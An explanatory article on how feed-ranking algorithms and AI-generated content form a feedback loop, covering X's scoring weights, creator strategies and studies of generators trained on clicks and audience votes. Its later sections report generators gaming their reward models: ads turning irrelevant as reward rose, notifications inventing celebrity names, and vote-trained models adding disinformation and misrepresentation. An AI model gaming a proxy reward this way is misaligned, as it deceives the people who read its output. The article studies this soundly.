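# Generative producers and recommendation algorithms as a coupled system

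## How recommenders and generated content form a loop

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items each user sees on a platform, such as posts on X, short videos on TikTok, songs on Spotify, or advertisements. A creator is any person, company or program that supplies items to a platform and gains when people see them. Creators have long adapted their work to what recommenders promote. Many now do so with a generator, a generative AI model that produces text, images, audio or video. Generated content is any item made wholly or mainly with a generator, regardless of quality.

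Ranking influences what creators make, and people's reactions to that content become data used to build the next version of the ranking. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) therefore models the recommender, its users and its creators as one coupled system.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. According to X's description of the May 2026 release, the system gathers candidate posts when a user opens the app. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows. To find posts by other accounts, the system turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked accounts.

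Next comes prediction. X uses a neural network whose design comes from Grok-1, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so able to write). For each remaining post the network estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute its author, report it and so on. Observable actions such as clicking, watching, liking and sharing go by the name of engagement. A measured quantity that moves an item up or down, such as a predicted click, is a ranking signal. X combines its predictions in a weighted sum:

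score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The weights set how much each reaction counts. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights for August 2026 as about 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. If the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, its score is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.095. If post B's chances are 4%, 2% and 0.2%, its score is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.16, so it ranks higher with fewer than half the expected likes. A report has a weight of −234 according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code. If the model also gives a 0.04% chance that this user reports post B, the post loses 0.094 and drops below post A.

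The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. A claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes, and JOPR traces it to people confusing these predictions with counts.

The system adjusts some scores after the sum. By the same reading, a stranger's post keeps 75% of its score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35.

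Other large feeds work similarly. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a light model that cuts the pool to between 10 and 100 videos, followed by prediction, scoring and ordering. Because the product is video, the system predicts how long the user will watch, whether they will reach the end, and whether they will ask for less of the same. *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists the chance that a user watches for less than three seconds. Neither page gives any weights.

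Published code is weaker evidence of how a feed works than it seems. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced an older X repository, last overhauled in 2025, backwards from the visible timeline. They found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The 2026 release does include weights, but these change. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one creator's reading of the code from late November 2026 or shortly after, gives the weight of a like as 0.708 and that of "not interested" as −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. The additive scoring formula has lasted longer than any of the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that X kept it from 2023 to 2026 while cutting the reply weight from 13.5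 to 5. They also point out that, because the scores are added, enough predicted likes can make up for a low chance of replies.

Recommenders rank items on more than predicted engagement. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, distinguishes the core of a ranking algorithm, which adds up engagement predictions, from the full version, which also estimates whether an item is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. According to Mick, X's code includes a check called "llm slop" for machine-written replies.

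### Why a creator's income depends on the score

Some platforms give creators a share of the advertising revenue from their videos, and some pay bonuses from a reward fund. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) reports that TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for virality, which in August 2026 meant at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Other creators earn money by selling their own goods or endorsements, and Instagram now has AI-made influencers that promote brands alongside the human ones. Political campaigns and accounts that hope to earn later value reach even when it brings no immediate income.

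All of this income depends on somebody seeing the item, which in a ranked feed depends on its score. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list, so small differences in score become large differences in visibility, and would do so even if every prediction were perfectly accurate. On X, a post ranked 60th for a user earns nothing from that user at that moment, even if it only narrowly missed being shown. Li and Banks conclude that creators who live off visibility may not be able to afford to opt out of making what the feed ranks highly, including material they would despise as viewers.

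### The loop in four steps

1. The platform scores the available items and shows each user the ones at the top.
2. Creators observe what the platform showed: their own view counts and payouts, and the formats that keep appearing in other people's successful posts.
3. Creators produce more of it.
4. The recommender retrains on users' reactions to the new mix of items, and the scoring begins again.

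De Pasquale and colleagues describe this loop with a set of equations. Each party has an internal state x (a user's tastes, a creator's habits, a recommender's model) and an output y (clicks, new videos, a ranked list). A user's next state depends on their current state and on what the recommender showed them, x<sub>t+1</sub> = f(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>). The recommender and the creators follow equations of the same kind. Because each party's output is another's input, a small early advantage can grow with every round.

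Part of the loop runs faster than retraining. The inputs that Meta lists for its predictions include how often other people have watched a reel to the end, so a video that did well this morning can score higher this afternoon with no change to the model.

The loop does not require AI on the creators' side, and it need not do harm. If the score tracked quality, meaning the features of an item that make users better off, creators trying to raise their scores would make better items. But platforms cannot observe quality directly, so they rank by a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as watch time, and problems begin when the score diverges from quality. Gaming is effort that raises an item's score without making users better off.

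### What generators change

The obvious change is that content costs less to make. Suppose a short video takes $500 of work and the platform pays $1 per thousand views. The creator needs 500,000 views to break even. If a generator cuts the cost to $1, a thousand views cover it, and the creator can make a hundred variants for $100 to see which one the feed promotes. X's discount on repeated posts restrains a single account that uploads all hundred, but it doesn't affect a hundred accounts that upload one each.

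Generative tools also speed up adaptation. A person who notices a successful format may need days to film something like it, but Li and Banks describe tools with thousands of templates that turn a still photograph into a short video in a few taps. Some platforms supply generative tools themselves. YouTube, for example, has built Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 into Shorts, its short-video feed.

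The remaining change is that engineers can train a generator directly to maximise clicks or watch time. This has no real counterpart among human creators, who see a view count and have to guess what caused it.

### Goodhart's law, strategic classification and performative prediction

Three ideas from economics and machine learning describe parts of this loop.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In a feed, for example, finishing a video is a fair sign that the viewer liked it, until creators cut their videos to six seconds so that everyone finishes. X seems to have had this problem with replies. According to Mick, in November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies, with a rule that a labelled post gets no credit for the replies the model predicts. The public code did not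 show whether the rule was already active.

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people alter the features that a decision rule uses. A creator whose item has features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If f is the scoring rule, expressed in the same units as the cost, the creator picks the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). For example, a creator who learns that a feed gives replies more weight than likes might end every post with a question. The formula doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement, since a question may start a good conversation or a pointless one. Generators lower c, and when c is close to zero, creators will make changes that raise the score only slightly.

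Performative prediction describes a model whose deployment changes the data it is later trained on. For example, if a recommender predicts that cat dramas will hold attention, the feed fills with them, creators make more, and the next training log consists largely of people watching cat dramas. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once it is in use. Retraining picks the settings θ<sub>t+1</sub> that best fit D(θ<sub>t</sub>), and using those settings produces new data D(θ<sub>t+1</sub>). The process stabilizes if retraining returns the settings it started from. The model then predicts well on data that its own use has produced, but this is no evidence that users would prefer the resulting feed to a different one.

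Creators can also reach an equilibrium, a state in which no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. If everyone posts fifteen-second clips, and any creator who switched to longer ones while the others didn't would lose views, nobody switches, even if viewers and creators would all be happier with longer clips.

### What counts as AI slop

The usual worry about the loop is that it fills feeds with AI slop, which is low-effort generated content made mainly to collect views or money, though each study defines it differently. The word "slop" dates from around 1400, when it meant waste, and it later meant animal feed. According to Li and Banks, users of the forum 4chan applied it to lazy films in the 2010s, and it came to describe AI pictures once image generators became popular. The definition Cambridge Dictionary added in June 2025 also covers content made by people, since it describes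 slop as internet content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence".

Many users instead define slop by what they can see in it. Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums. Most complaints were about visible features, such as melted faces, cruelty to animals and plots that made no sense. But some people rejected images only because a machine had made them, including one image whose message they approved of. Based on this analysis, Li and Banks define slop as generated content that has basic defects, that platforms' incentives help to spread, and whose worth audiences dispute.

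In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) dispute the contempt for slop. They doubt that anyone will find a formal boundary between slop and other content, and instead offer three typical features: surface competence with little underneath, far less effort than the result would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. Their main argument is that people want more content than humans can supply, because the audience for most narrow interests is too small to repay the cost of making anything. Once that cost is near zero, somebody can serve those audiences, even with content that is worth having but not very good. They add that critics once dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings and the songs of Tin Pan Alley in similar terms.

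The argument is strongest for personal and very specific content, such as a video of your grandmother walking on the moon. It fits the best-known slop less well. Li and Banks open with a one-minute saga about a betrayed ginger cat that drew 186.5 million views, and human creators would not have considered an audience of that size too small to serve. Views in a ranked feed also don't show that demand existed beforehand, since the recommender determined who saw the video. Some of the Reddit users had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still got slop. Other critics object that *Why Slop Matters* overlooks hidden social harms, privacy and the erosion of creative communities.

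Still, some of the demand is real. In the Reddit sample, the researchers coded 68 expressions of enjoyment, some ironic and some not. They had collected the sample by searching for a derogatory term, so it is not a basis for estimating what share of viewers feel the same.

### Amount, exposure and harm

Arguments about slop often conflate how much generated content exists, how much of it people see, and whether it leaves anyone worse off. Evidence about one seldom settles another. Li and Banks cite Spotify's removal of 75 million "spammy" tracks, which is evidence of how much exists, but a track can sit in a catalogue without a single listener. The ginger cat's 186.5 million views measure exposure. They don't show whether viewers enjoyed that minute, regretted it, or would otherwise have watched something better.

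Judging harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and the answer can differ between viewers and creators. Viewers may be content with a feed that takes audiences away from human musicians or illustrators. This loss of views, income or output by human creators is called displacement, and it depends far more on how much generated content people see than on how much is uploaded. For example, deleting half of a platform's generated uploads would affect nobody if those uploads had no viewers.

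## How creators find out what a feed rewards

Most creators work out what a feed rewards from their own statistics and other people's hits, without training a model. The crudest method, which needs almost no information, is to post a great deal and see what becomes popular.

### Posting in volume

Suppose each upload has a small chance p of taking off, and uploads succeed or fail independently. All N uploads fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one hit is

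1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If each upload has a 0.1% chance of becoming a hit, ten uploads give a 1% chance of at least one hit, a hundred give 9.5%, and a thousand give 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 uploads, even if the videos never get better.

Marketers were already doing this with human performers. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, analysed more than half a dozen campaigns in which apps and other services paid people to open new accounts and post hundreds or thousands of videos, hoping to "brute-force" TikTok's recommender. The campaigns drew over 2 billion views in about a year. One account promoting Tea, a dating-safety app, passed 60 million views with close to 300 videos, an average of roughly 200,000 views each. With generators, some brands now publish hundreds of times a month without paying creators or shipping free samples, according to Shopifreaks'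 *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider.

The formula overstates this strategy's chance of a hit, because uploads from one operation are rarely independent. If a thousand videos are ten ideas, each in a hundred near-identical versions, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the operator effectively has ten chances and the odds of a hit drop back to 1%. The operator also doesn't know p. Say there is an even chance that viewers have some taste for the format (p = 0.002) or none at all (p = 0). The average is still 0.001, but a thousand uploads now give only a 43% chance of a hit, and more uploads can't raise it above 50%.

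Spam limits weaken the strategy further. A platform that blocks an account after a hundred uploads leaves its owner with the 9.5% chance. X's discount on repeated posts lowers p for each extra post competing for the same viewer. YouTube targets the payout instead by denying advertising money to mass-produced or repetitive videos, as Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* reported in August 2025. Operators who open new accounts to get around such limits start with a small advantage on X. JOPR found that X's code sets aside some exposure for little-seen posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. A recommender needs some such rule to learn about newcomers.

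### Copying whatever ranked first

Hits are public, so other creators can learn from one creator's lucky upload. Researchers have studied the resulting imitation most closely in web search, where authors compete to rank first for a query.

*White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025) describes the earliest controlled contest, in which 52 students competed over eight rounds for course credit. There were 31 queries, with five or six students competing on each. The students started from an example of a relevant document. After each round they saw the ranking and could revise their own text, but nobody told them how the ranker worked. Documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning had moved closer to earlier winners on measures such as the share of the query's words they contained, whether they started above or below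 the winners on that measure.

Moving toward the winner is sensible when past rankings are the only clue to the ranking rule. Suppose documents lie along a line and the ranker prefers some unknown point on it. If a rival's document outranks yours, that point is closer to theirs, so a small step in their direction is safe. The winner has no reason to move. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this behaviour leads to an equilibrium and can reduce the range of relevant material on offer. With several queries per topic, the contest may never settle. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) shows that authors who keep making their best response to one another can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

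Language models imitate too. In *CSP*, four copies of Llama 3.1, a small open model, competed against one another on each of 30 queries for 30 rounds. Each copy had its own persona, such as a student or a professional editor, and its prompt included recent rankings. The human comparison came from a contest with four students per query, 15 queries and seven rounds, reported in *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025).

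| | Students | Llama agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct documents out of four, after seven rounds | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.75 |
| Quality grade of the top document, out of 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Wins by the best player, as a multiple of chance | 2.62 | 1.4 |

The agents' documents were more alike, but after seven rounds the gap in outright copying was tiny. Some of the similarity may come from the design, since copies of one model write alike even before they imitate anyone. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. With five copies of Google's Gemma 2, only about half the documents in a ranking were still distinct by the end. When the researchers told Llama agents not to copy, more documents stayed distinct, but quality and relevance were lower in most rounds, so some of the copied material was evidently useful.

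Bardas and colleagues also had bots built on GPT-4o compete against students who did not know they had artificial rivals. The bots played three rounds on 15 queries. One bot saw pairs of past documents, with a note of which had ranked higher. Its average climb in rank was 0.098, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible climb, compared with 0.029 for its student rivals. A second bot saw whole past rankings and averaged 0.05, while its student rivals averaged −0.013. Raters judged 80% of the bots' documents relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'. The first bot did worse than its student rivals on quality, and the second did better.

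In preliminary trials on records of old contests, the bots that saw only top-ranked documents did worst. Comparing winners with losers seems to be more informative than studying winners alone, but people learning from a feed see few of the posts that failed. If 100,000 people post cat dramas with a 0.1% chance of success, and 1,000 people post carpentry videos with a 0.2% chance, about a hundred cat dramas and two carpentry videos will take off. Someone scrolling the feed would conclude that it rewards cat dramas, although a carpentry video has twice the chance of success.

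*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) summarises contests among humans, among agents and between the two in which imitation appeared. Imitation can also partly make up for a lack of training. In *RLRF* (2025), agents trained on a ranker's feedback started ahead, but untrained rivals had narrowed the gap by round 30. All these rankers scored the text itself, whereas a feed ranks by viewers' predicted reactions, so a faithful copy can fail in a feed because viewers have had enough of the original.

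### Testing on live viewers

To find out which part of a hit mattered, a creator has to change one part and keep the rest, because copying the whole hit doesn't reveal this.

YouTube's software for creators lets them test up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two on one video, according to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*. YouTube shows the versions to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks, then shows everyone the version with the most watch time. It uses watch time rather than click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown) because a title should also keep people from clicking on the wrong video. YouTube (2025) reported that creators had used the thumbnail test more than 15 million times since its launch in 2023. Title tests opened on December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land.

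Many of these tests end without a winner, and YouTube warns creators to expect this. Detecting small differences takes a lot of viewers. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 5% click-through rate from a 4% one takes about 6,700 showings of each version, and telling 4.2% from 4% takes more than 150,000. A large channel can therefore detect smaller differences than a small channel can.

The tool doesn't cover Shorts or videos made for children, so a maker of short clips has to post several versions and compare how they perform. Generators make this easy. Shopifreaks describes brands using AI to produce more versions of a post that has already done well.

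Makers of micro-dramas, serials with episodes of one to three minutes, test the story itself. For *Audience in the Loop*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people, mostly writers, directors and producers of micro-dramas for Chinese platforms. Some teams release short clips before the series to see how viewers react to a pairing of characters, a costume or a plot turn. One director said when a new episode starts slowly, teams buy targeted traffic and watch the data for about 30 minutes, hoping to trigger a second round of recommendations.

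In the most detailed case, viewers of a romance kept commenting that the second male lead was more handsome. The team rewrote the script to give him more scenes and close-ups. By the fourth episode, likes had risen 115%, comments 70% and shares 263%. The writer who made the change reported these numbers, and there was no version without the change to compare them with. The series might have gained likes by then anyway as it found its audience.

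Other interviewees distrusted the data. Paid promotion inflates view counts, a few very active users dominate the comments, and one director had stopped reading comments because it was impossible to tell real ones from AI-generated ones. A creator who rewrites a plot to please commenters may be responding to comments written by another company's marketing software. Cao and colleagues found that rewriting in response to comments as they arrive is not yet standard in the industry. Several interviewees said that relying on feedback made their work formulaic and exhausted them, and one screenwriter said the conflict between market demands and creative freedom was a decisive reason for leaving a company.

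### A supplement seller and a kitten channel

In February 2026 Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, explained on YouTube how to make a hit advertisement for a supplement brand named Rosabella. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory*, published that July, describes his method. Chang copied the script from another account's video and changed it to suggest a remedy long known in Asia or Africa. He used Google's Veo 3 to generate a woman who urges people to watch, and the artificial-presenter tool HeyGen to generate a second woman speaking on a stage. He made the voice with ElevenLabs and assembled the video in CapCut. It reached 1.3 million views on TikTok and, according to the title of Chang's tutorial, earned $67,420.

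Operators like Chang earned commissions on sales, so they could see which videos sold bottles as well as which ones drew viewers. A competitor, Humann, alleges in a lawsuit that Rosabella coached creators through a private channel on the chat service Discord. A shared channel would let one member's discovery spread quickly to the others. A related company's job advertisement asked for ten AI videos a day, "following our preset scripts and styles", so the operation combined copying with volume.

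Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, defends the work by saying it has helped the people who make the videos. At a meetup, he said some had become millionaires and described one who could pay the mortgage after losing a job. His defense does not address the complaint about buyers. Humann says that the videos' health claims are unfounded and that nearly all of their "doctors" are AI-generated. Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, replies that Humann has not plausibly shown that Ambrosia induced the creators' conduct.

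Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes clips about an animated kitten and his muscular father. He generates the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with KlingAI and edits the clips with other software. Garilao told Michigan Public that each clip takes one or two hours and that he posts one or two a day. He gets the same feedback as any YouTube channel, through views, comments and a share of advertising revenue.

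Garilao's best month was May 2025, when he earned $9,000 after adding characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular family of AI-generated memes that includes a shark in Nike sneakers. At his usual pace, he would have made 31 to 62 clips that month, working at most four hours a day. That works out to between about $70 and $290 an hour, although older clips probably brought in part of the money. Neither article gives the price of any tool, so these are earnings before software costs.

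He describes the work as a fun, creative way to use a new technology. He thinks up the stories himself, choosing ones he finds funny, and says plenty of people want to see them. The channel's nearly 600,000 subscribers are better evidence of this than its 500 million views, because people have to decide to subscribe. Comments calling the videos slop used to bother him, but now he answers them with a heart and thanks people for the engagement.

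### Dashboards, advice and published code

Platforms want creators to succeed, and they share much of what they know. YouTube's Ask Studio is a chatbot that answers creators' questions about their own statistics and audience. Its Inspiration tab offers nine video ideas for every prompt and uses audience behaviour to explain why each could work. This saves creators some trial and error, but it may also steer many of them towards the same ideas. TikTok goes further with its AI Video Maker, which generates shoppable clips for sellers, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

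Creators have uneven access to performance data. Some small micro-drama teams told Cao and colleagues that they could see only limited statistics and relied on outside ranking sites or on the platform's keyword summaries, which one creator considered useless for creative work. Creators can also struggle to tell whether a post failed because viewers disliked it or because the platform held it back. In August 2026, X announced a tool to show users whether its systems had restricted their account or posts, PCWPlus reported in *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*.

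X has also published its ranking code, and advice based on it appears fast. When X released a version in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) published growth tips the same day, including the claim that a reply you engage with is worth roughly 150 likes. That number was probably almost three years old, since Bekavac and Mayer recount the same ratio from documentation that accompanied the 2023 release. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X published its working weights only on August 13, 2026, and under those a reply is worth ten likes. Two weeks later, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained native video, reply loops and link penalties to musicians. The site skills.sh carries X's scoring rules as a "skill", a package of instructions for an AI agent, so an agent can write posts to fit the formula without its owner reading it.

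Creators can learn from the weights that X values a copied link at forty likes, which would take a great many posts to discover from view counts alone. But the formula doesn't show what makes X's neural network predict that a particular viewer will copy a link. The researcher Thickstun told Engadget, for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, that such networks are moving decisions beyond the understanding of even the engineers who work on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use Twitter's published formula to game the ranking, but creators who know that copied links count for a lot still have to post videos to find out which ones make people copy the link.

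## Training a generator on clicks, rankings and audience votes

A thumbnail test can teach a creator something, but it doesn't change the generator that makes the next thumbnail. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train the generator on such results. The generator produces an output, the output gets a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires many outputs, and collecting real clicks on each one would be too slow. Engineers therefore usually first train a separate reward model on past data to predict how well an output would do, and use its predictions as the rewards. The generator can then raise its score either by appealing to people or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

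### AdLlama and seven million pairs of ads

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements. It runs inside a Meta tool where an advertiser writes a text, sees suggested variations and chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

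Clicks depend on an ad's image, product and target audience as well as its words. To isolate the effect of the words, the researchers used records from an older feature that let advertisers write several texts for one ad. This gave them about 7 million pairs of ads that were identical except for the text. Each text had been shown at least 2,000 times, and each pair's label recorded which text had the higher click-through rate.

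The reward model gives each text a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r₁ − r₂)</sup>)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The team also tried predicting click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ordering similar texts.

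The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect judge would often be wrong, because chance decides many of these contests. If two texts with true click-through rates of 3.2% and 3% were each shown 2,000 times, the better one would win only about 64% of the time.

Meta then trained the generator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much any single update can change the model. PPO looked for the generator π that maximizes the average, over many ads, of

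r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π<sub>ref</sub>) − α · length(y)

Here x is the prompt with the advertiser's text and y is the rewrite.

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the rewrite.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy from before this training. If the frozen copy would write a certain text one time in a thousand and the new generator writes it one time in ten, that text contributes ln(100), or about 4.6. KL is the average of these logarithms over everything the new generator writes, and β sets its price.
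- length(y) counts the word pieces in the rewrite, at a price of α each. The researchers added this term because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

Even with both penalties, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps while the reward kept rising, as Goodhart's law would predict. The team therefore chose an earlier saved version, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgments.

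From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated ads. Over the ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. They also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but no more ads.

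The extra variations could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better, because they gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. The experiment varied which model advertisers had, so it can't separate this effect from better writing.

Clicks also stood in for purchases, which were too rare to give a steady signal. An ad that drew curious people who bought nothing would still score well. The reward did not measure accuracy, although an advertiser, who presumably knew the product, had to approve each text before it ran.

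Meta owned the generator, the click records, and the system that decided who saw each ad. Its engineers trained the generator only once, using human-written ads, but Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into later rounds of training.

### Learning from a ranking alone

People outside a platform have no such records, but they can see which items rank above others. *RLRF*, short for reinforcement learning from ranker feedback, tests how well a generator can learn from such rankings in simulated search contests. A ranker orders several versions of a document for a query, and the top and bottom versions become a training pair. The researchers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, to make the top version more likely and the bottom version less likely than they were before training.

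The researchers collected training pairs for 450 queries in two ways. In one, a model revised the same document five times without rivals. In the other, five copies of a model competed for 30 rounds, revising their documents after each ranking. The researchers then tested the trained agents on new queries against untrained agents built on other language models. With five players, each would win 20% of rounds by chance. An agent built on Mistral, a small open model, won 60% of rounds after training on the contests, while its best rival won 11%. Training on solo revisions raised its share only to 29%. Learning how opponents revise their documents therefore mattered more than learning which documents the ranker favors. The gains varied by model, and a Llama agent only tied with its best rival at 24%.

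Training on one ranker also carried over to others. One agent won 44% to 58% of rounds under three rankers it had not been trained on, but an agent trained on a different ranker won only 27% to 29%. A creator could therefore train an agent on a public ranker and gain some advantage under a secret one.

The trained agents stayed more faithful to the original document than untrained agents in most rounds. Faithfulness is the share of an agent's sentences that the original supports, as judged by a model that checks whether one text follows from another. This share was above half for both kinds of agent in the first four rounds. These rankers score how well a document matches a query, so an invented fact brings little benefit unless it improves the match. An invented fact may bring more benefit when agents are trained on clicks, since people may click on a claim because it is surprising.

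### Why Kuaishou stopped at selection

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, had a good reward model for clicks but decided not to train its generator on it. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which writes phone notifications promoting videos. A language model reads a description of a video and writes candidates in several styles, such as suspenseful or practical. The small reward model compares the candidates, and Kuaishou sends the winner. To train the reward model, the company sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users. In tests, the model picked the notification with more clicks in about 74% of pairs.

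The researchers also tried PPO, DPO and a related method. They found that celebrity names and specific numbers often raise clicks substantially, and that training on clicks can amplify this until the generator takes shortcuts and invents facts. They give no error rates, so the size of the problem is unknown, but its cause is clear from the design, because the reward model receives only the notifications. If a notification names a pop star but the video shows a street singer, the reward model can't detect the error.

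Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates relies on the same flawed scores as reinforcement learning but does less harm. Suppose one candidate in 200 names a celebrity who isn't in the content, and the reward model always scores it highest. Picking the best of six candidates would send such a notification about 3% of the time. Reinforcement learning would make the generator slightly more likely to write one, then repeat the process with the updated generator for thousands of steps. Without a penalty, most notifications could end up naming a celebrity.

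Selection was enough to improve the results. The new notifications replaced 85.2% of the notifications from a much larger language model and raised the click-through rate on that share by 14.08%. Kuaishou had also filtered the generator's training examples, dropping notifications whose viewers often left the video quickly. This removes some clickbait, but not clickbait that leads to an entertaining video.

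*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports a field deployment on Meta's experimentation platform that also leaves the generator untrained. An off-the-shelf language model writes five versions of an ad, a model trained on the advertiser's past experiments ranks them, and the language model is given the ranking and writes five more. The best candidates are then shown to live viewers, equally often at first and then in proportion to the current probability that each is the best, a method known as Thompson sampling. The language model retains nothing from one campaign to the next, but each extra round of revision gives it another chance to produce an ad that the ranking model overrates.

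### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured how training on an audience's votes changes a model's accuracy. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

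For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 personas, each of whom read both versions and chose one. The personas came from a collection of character biographies that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They weren't shown the source, so they couldn't check either version against it.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the version that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other version. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two versions. Both methods are milder than AdLlama's training because the model imitates the preferred versions in a single pass through the data.

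El and Zou then compared the trained models with their untrained versions. On social media, personas preferred posts by Qwen trained with text feedback in 57.51% of comparisons, 7.51 points above a tie. In their summary, El and Zou call this excess win rate a "7.5% engagement boost", but they did not measure clicks or viewing time. The other gains over the untrained models ranged from 0.08 to 6.26 points.

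GPT-4o judged the test outputs for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each.

| Problem | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: untrained | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
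| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Eighteen of the 20 changes are increases. Both exceptions are for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell while the posts became more popular, so training on votes can increase popularity without increasing disinformation.

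These percentage increases come from small counts. Qwen's social media disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, and its sales misrepresentation rose 57.1%, from about 9 pitches to 15.

"Disinformation" here also means only numbers or other quantitative claims that GPT-4o identified as absent from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This definition would include true figures from elsewhere and miss false claims without a number.

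El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, Qwen's disinformation with text feedback again reached 4.79%, while Llama's again fell under both methods.

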